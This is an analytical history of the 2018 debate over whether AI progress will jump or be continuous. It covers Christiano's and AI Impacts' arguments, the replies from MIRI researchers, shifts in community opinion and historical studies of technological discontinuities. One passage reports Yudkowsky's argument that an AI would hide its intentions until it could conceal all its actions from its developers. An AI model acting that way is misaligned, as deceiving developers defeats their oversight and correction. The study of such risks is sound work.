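Christiano considered several other routes to a jump. One was that AGI might depend on a "secret sauce", a single missing insight. In the comments, a reader suggested looking for sudden, large improvements in how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of the problem. Christiano said that common and economically important improvements of this kind would probably change his view a lot, and that even one would change it a bit. The reader offered some tentative candidates, including the fast Fourier transform and public-key cryptography. In 2019 someone else proposed fast matrix multiplication. Christiano answered that Strassen's algorithm, the first to scale better than the textbook method, was still slower for every matrix that computers of the 1970s could handle. Like Strassen's algorithm, most of the other candidates were decades old.

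Only one of Christiano's answers clearly depended on the state of AI in 2018. He was responding to the suggestion that AI might suddenly cross a threshold of "universality", beyond which it can learn anything. He replied that people could probably already build universal AIs, which would reach any level of ability given enough time, but that nobody did because they would be extremely slow. He said that the full argument was too complicated to give there and that his case did not rest on it.

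In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he also considered whether enlarging a trained model could itself produce a jump. He briefly dismissed this because someone would train a worse model first. It would have been natural to cite a scaling law here, and Hestness and colleagues had reported smooth scaling curves in 2017, but Christiano relied on his general premise about worse versions.

### AI Impacts' eleven arguments

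AI Impacts observed that jumps equal to more than ten years of earlier progress seem rare in technology, although it had not finished the historical study behind this claim. It argued that anyone who expects such a jump in AI therefore needs a reason to think AI is special. It considered eleven possible reasons and found none of them convincing, but left the question open.

| Reason to expect a jump | AI Impacts' main reply | What the reply depends on |
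|---|---|---|
| Humans far outdo closely related species | Evolution was not selecting for what humans do best | Long-established biology |
| Small differences in brain size seem to matter greatly | If extra hardware paid off that well, developers would already be using a great deal of it | Economic reasoning |
| AI will improve AI | Feedback loops are common and rarely run very far | General observation |
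| Intelligence may be one simple algorithm | People have discovered many simple things, with few jumps | History of technology |
| Developers can copy an AGI cheaply | The copies replace slightly worse software | Experience with ordinary software |
| Training takes far more computing power than running, so many copies could run at once | Again, the copies replace slightly worse software | Experience with ordinary software |
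| The first AGI may start high on some new measure | If the measure mattered, people would have made earlier progress on a broader one | General reasoning |
| AlphaZero mastered several games with one system | A single case says little about AI in general | An AI result from 2017 |
| An AI that matches people at everything will far exceed them at some things | People can usually use a new tool before it replaces them | Everyday examples, such as drivers using computer navigation |
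| Value may leap at a threshold | Developers will spend heavily to reach it, which uses up most of the gain | Economic reasoning and nuclear weapons |
| Overtaking humans is itself a threshold | People differ in skill, and tasks differ too | Everyday observation |

The reply about thresholds explains why smooth progress should be more common in things people care about than in technical measurements. If guns can fire bullets at 100 meters per second, and one that fired at just over 500 would be a hundred times more useful, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make it. Bullet speed may leap when that gun arrives, but buyers would pay so much more for it that value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts thought nuclear weapons might fit this pattern, because their explosive power per kilogram jumped but their cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump. AI Impacts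 called this a theoretical argument and did not know how well the evidence supported it. The argument also requires people to see the threshold coming, and AI developers might not.

AI Impacts could not see how easy copying of software would cause a jump, though it can magnify one that happens for some other reason. They gave the example of a new audio player, which anyone can install on millions of machines at once, but those machines already have players that are nearly as good. Human-level software produced in 2018 would have spread very quickly and caused an enormous change, but it would already have been a jump before anyone copied it.

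The hardware argument comes closest to the later work on scaling. AI Impacts considered whether deep learning might already be the "one algorithm", needing only more hardware and some adjustment. It thought people would traditionally expect this to produce continuous progress, though some argued otherwise, and it promised to discuss hardware separately. It did not measure how much additional computing power would improve AI systems.

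AI Impacts said it had not investigated AlphaZero or examined other recent AI progress especially closely for jumps. It said that one substantial jump in recent AI, on a measure people had been trying to improve, would make it expect more jumps near AGI. The page based its case for continuity on the base rate of jumps in other technologies and the weakness of the reasons for making AI an exception. AI Impacts last revised the page in May 2020, so some of the wording may be later than 2018, but the revision did not bring in scaling laws either.

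### Could someone have written this in the mid-2000s?

In a 2020 question-and-answer session, Garfinkel said that Christiano's essay seemed to have been influential in shifting views, but that he saw no clear reason why it "couldn't have been written in the mid-2000s". If he is right, the essay did not require new evidence about AI.

He is mostly right. Christiano's premise about worse versions, his answer on chimpanzees and his picture of accelerating growth all draw on material that was available in 2005. The exceptions are his claim about universal AIs, which he set aside, and some remarks in the comments. Nearly all of AI Impacts' page also relies on older material. Only one of its eleven sections, on AlphaZero, needs a recent result, and that section concerns an argument for the opposite view. The base rate of jumps is a partial exception. The inventions behind it were old, but AI Impacts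 had only been compiling case studies since 2015, so an author in 2005 would have had to assert that jumps were rare without a list of cases to cite.

There was less to argue against in 2005, however, because Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, his 2013 report and Bostrom's book had not yet appeared. In much of his essay, Christiano replies to arguments that those works made familiar.

Some of the essay's arguments also predated 2018. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the essay as returning to some of Hanson's old arguments and adding others. One reader found Christiano's summary more convincing than Hanson's side of the 2008 debate usually was, but could not identify any obvious difference in content. Christiano thought the difference was that he had kept the part of Hanson's case he considered strongest. Hanson had also made many detailed claims, such as that intelligence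 is messy and has many parts. Christiano thought many of these were wrong and none were needed for this conclusion.

Garfinkel's remark concerns what Christiano needed to write the essay, not what led him to write it. Christiano worked at OpenAI in 2018, and seeing models improve steadily every day could have made him more confident or more inclined to write. But he had already combined explosive growth with continuous change in 2014, before OpenAI existed, so early access to its results cannot explain where his view came from. Some of his readers, however, may have found the argument plausible in 2018 partly because of the AI progress they had been watching.

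An argument based on old facts can still give people a good reason to change their minds, because only an ideal reasoner would have already worked out all the consequences of those facts. Philosophers of science discuss a similar problem, how a fact that is already known can support a new theory, as the problem of old evidence. Their standard example is the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, but physicists still gained a good reason to believe general relativity when Einstein showed in 1915 that it gives the right figure.

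Suppose a researcher starts at even odds between fast and slow takeoff and has never considered what evolution was selecting for. If the researcher thinks the leap from chimpanzees to humans is eight times as probable if takeoff will be fast, the odds of fast takeoff become 8 to 1, or 89 percent. After reading Christiano, the researcher decides that evolution's aims had a one-in-two chance of producing the leap even if takeoff will be slow. The ratio can then be no more than 2, so the researcher's belief in fast takeoff should fall to 67 percent or lower. The researcher has learned no new fact about apes or computers, but has corrected an estimate that left out one explanation for the leap.

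A change of this kind is justified only by the argument behind it. If the new explanation turns out to be flawed, the researcher should go back to an estimate closer to 89 percent, because no measurement supports the new one. The quality of the replies to the two essays therefore matters more than it would for an experimental result.

### The replies

The first replies were short. Bensinger (2018), in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, shared comments from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky thought AI Impacts' page, which Grace had written, raised the level of the debate "by a lot", but that many steps needed more detail. He did not find it obvious that the lack of evolutionary selection for scientific ability answers the observation that hominids became good at science so quickly. He also could not tell where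 Grace was using past technology to learn how effort turns into progress, and where she was merely grouping AI with other technologies and demanding strong proof that it was different.

The ambiguity raised in that second complaint is real. Jumps may be rare because of something about how research works, such as many people making small improvements, in which case one can ask whether AI research works that way. If there is no such reason, the count provides little more than a starting estimate.

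Soares thought that AIs able to rewrite themselves would probably gain intelligence in leaps, but he did not consider this the central disagreement. He expected different teams to build different kinds of systems, some of which would improve extremely steeply soon after they began to work. He compared this to a search engine, which gets much better in the short stretch between not working and working a little. An entirely new design might then pass all of human knowledge "in an afternoon". Grace replied that by a discontinuity she had always meant one system doing much better than the previous one, and that what happened inside a single training run mattered to her only if it led to that. Soares's scenario would still count as a discontinuity by her definition, but they disagreed about how likely it was.

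On 21 April 2019, fourteen months after the essays, a LessWrong user asked where the full rebuttals were. The user had seen none from an established researcher that was longer than a comment, and said that the longer the silence lasted, the less weight they gave to the possibility that the fast side was right. Rob Bensinger answered for MIRI that its researchers still disagreed with Christiano but had been too busy to write a response. That ordinary explanation makes the silence weak evidence against the fast side. Still, the user's remark shows how opinion could move during 2018 and 2019 without any experiment, since only one side had published a detailed case.

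Bensinger gave two of the reasons behind MIRI's view. Some of its researchers suspected that the world already had more hardware than AGI would need, so a new algorithm could immediately be used at full strength. They also thought AGI was more likely to depend on new insights. In what he admitted was a caricature, he compared the dispute to two people in the early twentieth century guessing how powerful a nuclear bomb would be, with one thinking of it as an improved version of TNT and the other as a small sun.

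Another participant made an argument that neither essay had addressed. If many copies of a twelve-year-old's mind had a thousand years to study the whole internet, they would probably accomplish little. Copies of the same person at nineteen might accomplish a great deal, because they could plan, divide up the work and notice when their approach was failing. What a mind can do with the same information may therefore change fairly suddenly somewhere between those ages. The participant called this highly speculative, but it is a reason to doubt Christiano's second premise, because minds just before and just after the change could perform almost equally well on any ordinary test.

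Yudkowsky replied at length in September 2021, going through Christiano's essay section by section in their debate. His main objection was that an earlier system with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the impact. He asked where to find the company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the chimpanzees whose spaceships got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He added that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first airplane were not airplanes that flew 80 percent slower.

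Some of the examples do not count against Christiano's premise, which concerns a version that *performs* slightly worse. A prototype that cannot fly performs much worse, however many of its parts are right. But if "slightly worse" refers to performance, the ease of leaving out a few ideas is no longer a reason to think that a slightly worse AGI will exist for long enough to matter, and Christiano needs another one. He could appeal to the many people trying to build useful AI. Yudkowsky answered that a company may decide to spend $100 million on scaling up a system only after it has seen an exciting result, so the investment that is supposed to make progress gradual may arrive after the jump.

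Yudkowsky also argued that smooth gains in ability can produce abrupt changes in behavior. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to get caught, but it would act once it was confident of hiding everything. AI Impacts had considered thresholds of this kind, but its reply does not cover this one. Gun makers spend money to reach a valuable bullet speed, whereas no developer is paying to improve an AI's ability to deceive its developer.

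Yudkowsky's third point was that delays in the economy might keep weak AI from raising world output much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes most of the time. He expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until everyone died, so he objected to Christiano's description of fast takeoff, in which growth passes through 3,000 percent a year. His argument works well against using output as the measure but less well against continuity in AI itself, because weaker systems could be highly capable even if approval delays their use.

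Yudkowsky accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance in his discussion of chimpanzees. The fact that evolution had different aims shows that AI *might* develop differently, he argued, but not what course it will take. He also argued that because evolution got from an ape to a mind that can build nuclear reactors by changing relatively few genes, a small change in design can bring competence in a great many fields at once. Christiano's reply does not refute this, because it explains why evolution passed over useful half-measures without establishing that they exist. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo called Christiano's answer influential but also criticized it, and he shifted only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

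### Readers who changed their minds

Several readers commented on Christiano's summary. One wrote that the post had moved them toward expecting a continuous takeoff, mainly by pointing out how little evolution had optimized chimpanzees for general intelligence, which they had never noticed. They had also assumed that a slow takeoff would be less dramatic, until Christiano showed them otherwise.

A second reader, apparently the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, answered that he had moved the other way, because he already knew Christiano's position and had expected a post with this much work behind it to be more convincing. This is sound reasoning, since a weaker case than expected is evidence against its conclusion. Christiano agreed that people who already knew his views should move away from them about half the time when they heard his arguments. The second reader also hoped to write up his own thoughts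 later. A participant in the April 2019 discussion mentioned that "Zvi" had said he would like to write a rebuttal, so both comments probably date from before then.

Another participant in that discussion said the essays had not been very convincing and that they had several counterarguments in mind, but that the essays "did make me update away from fast takeoff". Someone else said they basically believed the arguments for continuous takeoff, with some reservation because others still disagreed, and that most of their work now assumed continuous takeoff. This person's change of view had therefore already affected which research they did nine months before OpenAI published its best-known scaling laws.

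On 27 November 2019 another reader wrote that Christiano's post had changed how they talked about the run-up to AGI. In an undated comment, apparently from about the same time, someone wrote that the arguments had "shifted a lot of people's opinions significantly". A further reader reported moving strongly toward continuous takeoff "from a position of ignorance". That reader had no earlier view to give up, so their case fits the field gaining new members with new opinions at least as well as it fits veterans changing their minds.

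These readers were a handful of volunteers on one website, and people who have changed their minds are more likely to say so than people who have not. But those who explained what had moved them toward continuity mentioned the chimpanzee argument, the point that slow takeoff brings more change sooner, or the lack of a rebuttal. None mentioned a measurement of how AI improves with scale.

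## What participants say about when views changed

Commenters on Christiano's essay described their own views. Other people tried to describe the views of the whole community, and a few did so before OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020. These earlier accounts are especially useful because the 2020 results could not have influenced how people writing in 2019 explained the change in opinion.

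### Accounts from 2019

Adamczewski did his analysis at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research center that Bostrom directed. He discussed Christiano and Grace, who had dropped the assumption of a jump. He also discussed writers who worried less about alignment than about people misusing AI, war between great powers, or competition eroding human values. None of these worries depends crucially on a jump. In early 2019 he wrote that the newer arguments had "recently become prominent", though their supporters had generally worked them out in less detail than Bostrom had.

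What people published therefore changed before February 2019. A change in what they believed is harder to date, and Adamczewski remarked that it was often unclear which argument motivated whom. One reader had the impression that many people who worried about a jump thought it less than 50 percent likely but prepared for it anyway because so much was at stake. Such a person could have written about a sudden jump in 2014 and a gradual loss of control in 2019 while giving a jump a 30 percent chance the whole time.

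A 2019 forum discussion comes closer to recording opinions. One participant thought researchers had grown more optimistic since Bostrom's book because "more people appear to accept continuous takeoff". Many researchers this participant had talked to doubted that one project could leap ahead of the rest of the world, and a number of them distrusted predictions of jumps in general, though some still expected a fast takeoff. The participant's own argument for continuity was the familiar one that self-improving AI would extend a loop already present in the economy. That argument does not depend on measurements of AI.

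Others in the discussion thought the arguments had changed because the field had grown. The first participant replied that newcomers would have repeated the old arguments if they had found them convincing. That is fair, but newcomers to any field also have reasons to say something new.

The same participant mentioned that AI Impacts had recently interviewed several researchers, including Hanson, who doubted the main arguments for AI risk. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarized four of the interviews, including his own, in a newsletter titled *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*. All four researchers were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and thought discontinuities relatively unlikely. AI Impacts had chosen to talk to optimists, so the researchers' agreement is poor evidence of how common the view was. But the summary shows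 that Shah, who later gave his own account of the shift, already doubted there would be a discontinuity.

### An interview first recorded in 2019

Garfinkel had changed his own mind, and he explained why at length in a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). 80,000 Hours released the interview on 9 July 2020 but recorded it earlier. Garfinkel remembered recording it about a year before the release, while Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours put the first recording nine months before, in October 2019. Wiblin is probably right, because Garfinkel mentions in the interview that he has just started a doctorate at Oxford "this term", and Oxford's academic year begins in October. However, Garfinkel and his interviewer, Howie Lempel, later re-recorded several parts, so some of the remarks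 may date from after January 2020.

Garfinkel thought the classic arguments assumed a scenario he called the "brain in a box". In this scenario, AI systems do only narrow jobs for years and hardly change the world. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, someone has a single system with roughly the abilities of a human mind. He put the chance of a jump that large below 10 percent. He thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that economic and technological change would eventually become radically faster, but less than a 5 percent chance that, if it did, the transition would take two years or less. He admitted he did not really know where these numbers came from.

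Garfinkel gave several reasons for expecting gradual progress. Technologies usually improve continuously, and AI had so far improved through growing computing power and many small advances, much as Hanson had argued in 2008. Garfinkel's evidence from AI itself was a general impression of how the field had progressed. He had also not found a detailed case for the opposite view. He knew of nothing longer than about a page that used the evolution of human intelligence to argue for a jump in AI. Someone had told him that he was unfairly discounting arguments just because nobody had written them up properly.

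Garfinkel also described how a belief in computing power could lead people to expect a jump. If what AI can do depends mostly on how much computing power its developers use, some amount must be enough for AI to do everything people can do. If the human brain is a guide to that amount, and the largest training runs are already not far below it, such AI should arrive soon. But AI was doing very little of the world's work in 2019, so if it could do all of it within five or ten years, there would have to be a jump along the way. He found some of these steps "wonky" but said the argument persuaded some people. Researchers who already believed in scaling before the 2020 results could therefore see scaling as a reason to expect a fast takeoff.

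Lempel asked Garfinkel how much less weight he gave the case for AI risk than "a year and a half ago or something". Garfinkel answered that his estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen by roughly a factor of ten. Counting back from October 2019 puts the higher estimate in spring 2018, shortly after Christiano's essay, but the date is rough because Lempel chose the interval. Garfinkel gave a conference talk questioning the classic arguments later in 2018. The fall in his estimate does not directly measure his views on takeoff, because his objection to the brain in a box scenario was only one of his three main objections.

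### The exchange of July 2020

After 80,000 Hours released the interview, Garfinkel answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members had come to see AI as a top priority. One reader asked whether members had deferred to each other too much about AI risk. Garfinkel replied that he felt something had gone wrong in how the community formed its beliefs, but that he was not sure what.

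Garfinkel remembered that "a few years ago" the members most concerned with the long-term future felt strongly that AI was by far the most urgent problem. They thought the risk was very high, that AGI would more likely than not come soon, and that it would probably arrive suddenly. Some wondered whether to keep encouraging people to start doctorates in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they graduated. Existing criticisms of the classic arguments seemed weak. He was "pretty confident" that average views had shifted over the previous three years, and that people now gave lower probabilities both to discontinuous progress and to AGI arriving very soon.

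He doubted that new evidence could fully explain why people's views had changed. Many of the arguments for continuous progress that had recently influenced people did not need new evidence, as he had said of Christiano's essay, and some were more than a decade old. Some people had become more optimistic because modern AI learns from data instead of following hand-written rules, but machine learning had already largely taken over by the time Bostrom's book came out. He also saw little new evidence for long timelines, except that AGI had not arrived yet. He suggested that excessive deference and the arrival of less pessimistic people might have contributed, but he was "still confused, overall".

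When Garfinkel explained the shift, he did not mention scaling laws or GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had announced in May. He discussed GPT-3 elsewhere in the session, but as an example of how an AI's goals and abilities take shape together. When another reader asked about forecasts based on hardware, he said he gave them little weight because he doubted that feasible increases in computing power would be enough to automate everything people do. This was six months after OpenAI published its scaling laws. The laws could still have made him more confident that progress would be smooth, but he evidently did not see computing power as the main driver of AI progress.

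Max Daniel, who had been talking to researchers in this area since mid-2016, replied that Garfinkel's description mostly did not match his experience. He thought any large change in views must have happened among people he rarely met, or more than three years earlier. In 2016 he had already found MIRI and Christiano holding opposing views, and neither view had seemed especially dominant. At a meeting on AI strategy in late 2017 or early 2018, which he thought Garfinkel had also attended, he did not recall many people expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

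The earliest date in the exchange is summer 2017, and it comes from Daniel's memory. He recalled hearing a lot of talk then that the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk" had been replaced by something else. Some of it came from staff at key organizations, and some from the Leaders Forum, a meeting of people prominent in effective altruism. If he remembered correctly, the talk began at least six months before Christiano published his essay and also before Hestness and colleagues published their early scaling curves in December 2017, so neither publication could have started it.

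But Daniel did not say what the new model was. The old one included claims about a jump, a single dominant project and a particular way for AI to become dangerous, among other things, and people could have abandoned one claim without the others. He described Christiano's essay on takeoff as a later and more public sign of the same change, so he presumably thought takeoff was part of it. His other evidence from summer 2017 was a post in which Daniel Dewey expressed reservations about some of MIRI's research. That post shows disagreement within the field at the time, but a person can doubt MIRI's research and still expect a fast takeoff.

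Daniel thought few people had changed their minds in major ways. Most people he could think of who had well-thought-out views in 2017 still held roughly the same ones in 2020. He attributed the apparent shift mainly to younger researchers who tended to come from machine learning and to agree more with Christiano than with MIRI. He named Shah, Adam Gleave and Garfinkel as examples of those who had become prominent.

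Shah answered that his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's. Daniel had suggested that the researchers' training explained their opinions, but Shah pointed out that none of the people Daniel had named had started out in machine learning. Shah had studied programming languages, Gleave had worked on distributed computer systems, Garfinkel was in international relations, and Christiano's doctorate was in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that all of them had chosen to work with machine learning because they already disagreed with MIRI's approach and expected to accomplish more that way. Daniel accepted the correction and edited his comment, though he still had the impression that more people with a machine-learning background were entering the field.

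Shah did not mention scaling results either. Daniel mentioned GPT-3 once, saying he now met people who made fairly specific claims about how it was evidence that transformative AI would come soon. Those claims were about when such AI would arrive, not how suddenly.

Daniel also recalled that in 2016 and 2017 the people around him worried about a rumor that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", without knowing which people or how short. So opinions did leak out of laboratories, as they must have if early knowledge of results explains the change in views. But this rumor was about timelines and came with no experimental result. By the reasoning Garfinkel described in his interview, it should have made a jump seem more likely.

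### How newcomers can move an average

Garfinkel and Daniel could both have remembered correctly. Suppose that in 2016 a field has ten researchers, who on average give a jump a 60 percent chance. By 2020 the average has fallen to 30 percent, which could have happened in any of these ways:

| What happened | The ten veterans in 2020 | Newcomers | Average in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed their mind | 60% | 30 people at 20% | 30% |
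| Nobody joined | 30% | None | 30% |
| Some of each | 45% | 30 people at 25% | 30% |

In the first case, ten veterans at 60 and 30 newcomers at 20 give an average of (10 × 60 + 30 × 20) / 40 = 30. Someone who kept talking to the same ten people would notice no change, which fits Daniel's description. Someone who went to the big conferences would see opinion shift dramatically, which fits Garfinkel's.

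Daniel was thinking particularly of the people others regard as leading thinkers on AI risk. That group is so small that a few newcomers can easily change its average view. If five well-known researchers give a jump a 60 percent chance and three newly prominent ones give it 20 percent, the average falls from 60 to 45 percent without anyone changing their mind.

The first case assumes that newcomers arrive with the new opinion, but Garfinkel did not. Bostrom's book first got him interested in AI, and he initially found its argument about a single AI causing havoc quite convincing. He told Lempel that many people he knew had entered the field because of that book or Yudkowsky's essays. If this was typical, many newcomers arrived with something close to the old view and gave it up later. They would appear in the table as new members even though they had also changed their minds.

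Shah's correction makes a background in machine learning a poor explanation for why these particular researchers sided with Christiano, but it leaves open how much of the shift came from newcomers. If these researchers were already unconvinced by MIRI when they joined, they would still have moved the average. In that case, something must have persuaded them earlier, and the only possible reason in Shah's comment is that they judged MIRI's approach less promising.

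In a later discussion, a believer in fast takeoff, apparently Kokotajlo, argued that Christiano's side had a "win by default" because Bostrom and Yudkowsky had stopped arguing for their scenarios while Christiano kept publishing detailed posts. He partly blamed himself, since he had considered writing a point-by-point reply to the 2018 essays but never did.

That claim was mainly about which kinds of AI disaster people feared, and only partly about takeoff. Still, it fits Garfinkel's interview, where one of his reasons for doubting a jump was the lack of detailed arguments for it. It also fits *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, an April 2019 exchange about MIRI's silence. That silence could have affected newcomers most, because they had the fewest private conversations to draw on.

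### How far to trust these recollections

Garfinkel warned that his memory might be exaggerated and said he was "a bit fuzzy" on what his own views had been, which seriously weakens his account of what hundreds of other people believed. Daniel's account could be wrong in the opposite direction. People who gradually adopt a new view can easily come to feel that they always held it, so his colleagues' views might have seemed steadier than they were. Nobody in the exchange produced answers that the same people had given in both 2017 and 2020.

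In February 2018, Christiano and AI Impacts commented on how many people disagreed with them. These comments are useful evidence because they do not rely on memory. They are hard to reconcile with the talk Daniel remembered from the previous summer, if it meant that most researchers had already stopped expecting a jump. More likely, some people at a few organizations had stopped expecting one and overestimated how many others had too. Garfinkel thought in 2020 that the classic arguments had more influence outside the core group of safety researchers than inside it, as one would expect if the change had started within that group.

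Views also seem to have depended on where people lived. Daniel could not recall anyone seriously suggesting that AGI might arrive before someone could finish a doctorate. He remembered only Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, joking at a 2016 conference in Oxford that there would be time. Shah had heard people suggest it seriously, and wondered whether the San Francisco Bay Area and Europe differed in this.

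These participants were also not independent. Adamczewski and Garfinkel both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Daniel knew it well enough to describe an "arguably extreme spread of views" within it. He shared an office for months with people whose opinions he thought were badly mistaken, but never discussed those opinions with them. If people in the same office did not know each other's reasons, their impressions of the wider community's beliefs deserve only moderate weight.

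Deference makes it harder still to infer what individuals thought. Daniel remembered people in 2016 carefully interpreting short, cryptic remarks heard third-hand from some supposed authority. Lempel said the classic arguments had gained acceptance through something like an "information cascade", in which each person assumes that others have already checked an argument because so many people accept it. If thirty people follow the opinion of three, a change of mind by those three can look like thirty-three people reconsidering the evidence. Garfinkel added that people had often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic prominent members of the community were. If so, part of the shift may have been followers learning what the leaders had already thought.

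The old consensus may also have been weaker than people later remembered. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, objected during Garfinkel's question session that he and others had pointed out problems with the classic arguments years earlier. Garfinkel agreed, and added that Hanson and Grace had too. But Daniel quoted a passage that counted somewhat against Daniel's own account. In it, Hanson recalled that Yudkowsky had worried about a small team's software turning into a superintelligence "in a weekend", whereas people now mostly talked to him about losing control of individual AIs in a competitive world full of them. Daniel noted that this is evidence that the arguments changed, but it doesn't show when they changed or whether the same people had changed their minds.

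Participants also used "slow" and "sudden" loosely. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that people often confuse discontinuous progress with progress that is fast but continuous, and treats this distinction as important for understanding the supposed shift in arguments. Participants also varied widely in what they counted as slow. One reader of Adamczewski's essay was quite confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough for safety, but increasingly unsure about faster ones.

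Participants disagreed about what the old view had been. In the 2019 forum discussion, one participant did not remember Bostrom's book relying on a jump, and thought it predicted only very fast progress once AI could do everything humans can. Garfinkel told Lempel that, as far as he remembered, the book never directly compared the brain-in-a-box scenario with a smoother path. If he was right, many readers may have assumed a jump without deciding whether they believed in one. They could later have dropped that assumption without noticing, and so have no memory of changing their minds.

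## Historical studies of sudden technological progress

The 2018 essays relied partly on the historical claim that technologies rarely jump far ahead of their trends. AI Impacts spent more than five years checking this claim, publishing its first cases around New Year 2015 and its main results in April 2020, so it counted most of the cases after the essays appeared.

### How to measure a jump

The researchers chose a measure of progress, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected its record values over time. They then decided what shape the trend had followed, usually a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how far each new record was ahead of it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) uses a hypothetical example to show how to convert this lead into years. Five years ago, a measure stood at 600 units and had been rising by 2 units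 a year. An invention now raises it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses doublings instead of units. In *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, Grace (2015) did this for explosives. Their power for a given weight had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, so each doubling had taken more than 550 years. The first nuclear weapons added more than eleven doublings at once, which would have taken over 6,000 years at that rate.

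AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and "large" if it equals at least a hundred. A researcher then judges whether it is *robust*, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to fall outside any plausible continuation. Many large jumps in the data fail this test. Estimates of European book production, for example, are noisy and come at intervals of fifty or a hundred years, so a new figure can easily land a century ahead of the fitted curve. AI Impacts measured a jump of about that size after the invention of printing, but it was not much larger than others in nearby centuries.

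The method can also miss sudden progress that follows a long period of stagnation, as AI Impacts (2019) acknowledged in a description of its procedures. Because the researchers subtract the time that has passed, a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress overnight gets a score of zero, even though people who lived through the change would probably call it a jump.

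### The 2020 count

By April 2020 the researchers had examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, although *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives 37 at the start and 38 at the end. They found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, from 63 separate events. Only ten of the events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
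|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
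| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

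Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. Averaged across trends, they came at a rate of about 0.001 a year. For one trend over one decade, the chance is therefore

1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 0.01

or about 1 percent. Trends that had such a jump at some point averaged about 0.002 a year, which gives 2 percent a decade. Pooling all the years of all the trends lowers the rate to about 0.02 percent a year, or 0.2 percent a decade, but that figure depends heavily on how many trends happen to begin with thousands of years of poor data.

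Most people in the takeoff debate want to know whether AI will pass human level in the middle of a jump, whichever decade that happens in. For that question, the share of progress that comes in jumps is more relevant than a rate per year. On average, large, robust discontinuities accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress. Grace describes this as the chance that a given level of progress arose in such a jump.

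The choice between these two figures determines how much evidence someone needs to reach Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. Starting from 1 percent requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 50, compared with about 3 when starting from 14 percent. This comparison is rough because Christiano's test concerns world output rather than a trend in AI ability, but it shows that jumps can be rare in any given year even if a particular milestone has a fair chance of arriving through a jump.

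Discontinuities also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature of superconduction rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that somebody should check. If it is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress soon.

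### Nuclear weapons and some weaker cases

Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate if one treats the earlier trend as exponential, and still more than 3,000 years if one treats it as a straight line or drops the oldest data point.

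The jump largely disappears if one measures explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,000 a ton in 1920. Making one more atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $17,000 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if the whole cost of the Manhattan Project is divided among the nine bombs built by then. The comparison is crude because the TNT price covers only the explosive, while the nuclear price covers much more. AI Impacts also had no long series of prices, so it could not measure a discontinuity and could say only that the bomb was not obviously any improvement on this measure.

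*The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, apparently by Christiano and from February 2018, uses the same estimate. It finds that the bombs were about as expensive as conventional firebombing during the war, even after including the cost of the Manhattan Project. By 1950, though, nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper. Measuring cost makes the jump less abrupt, but a tenfold gain in five years is still not gradual.

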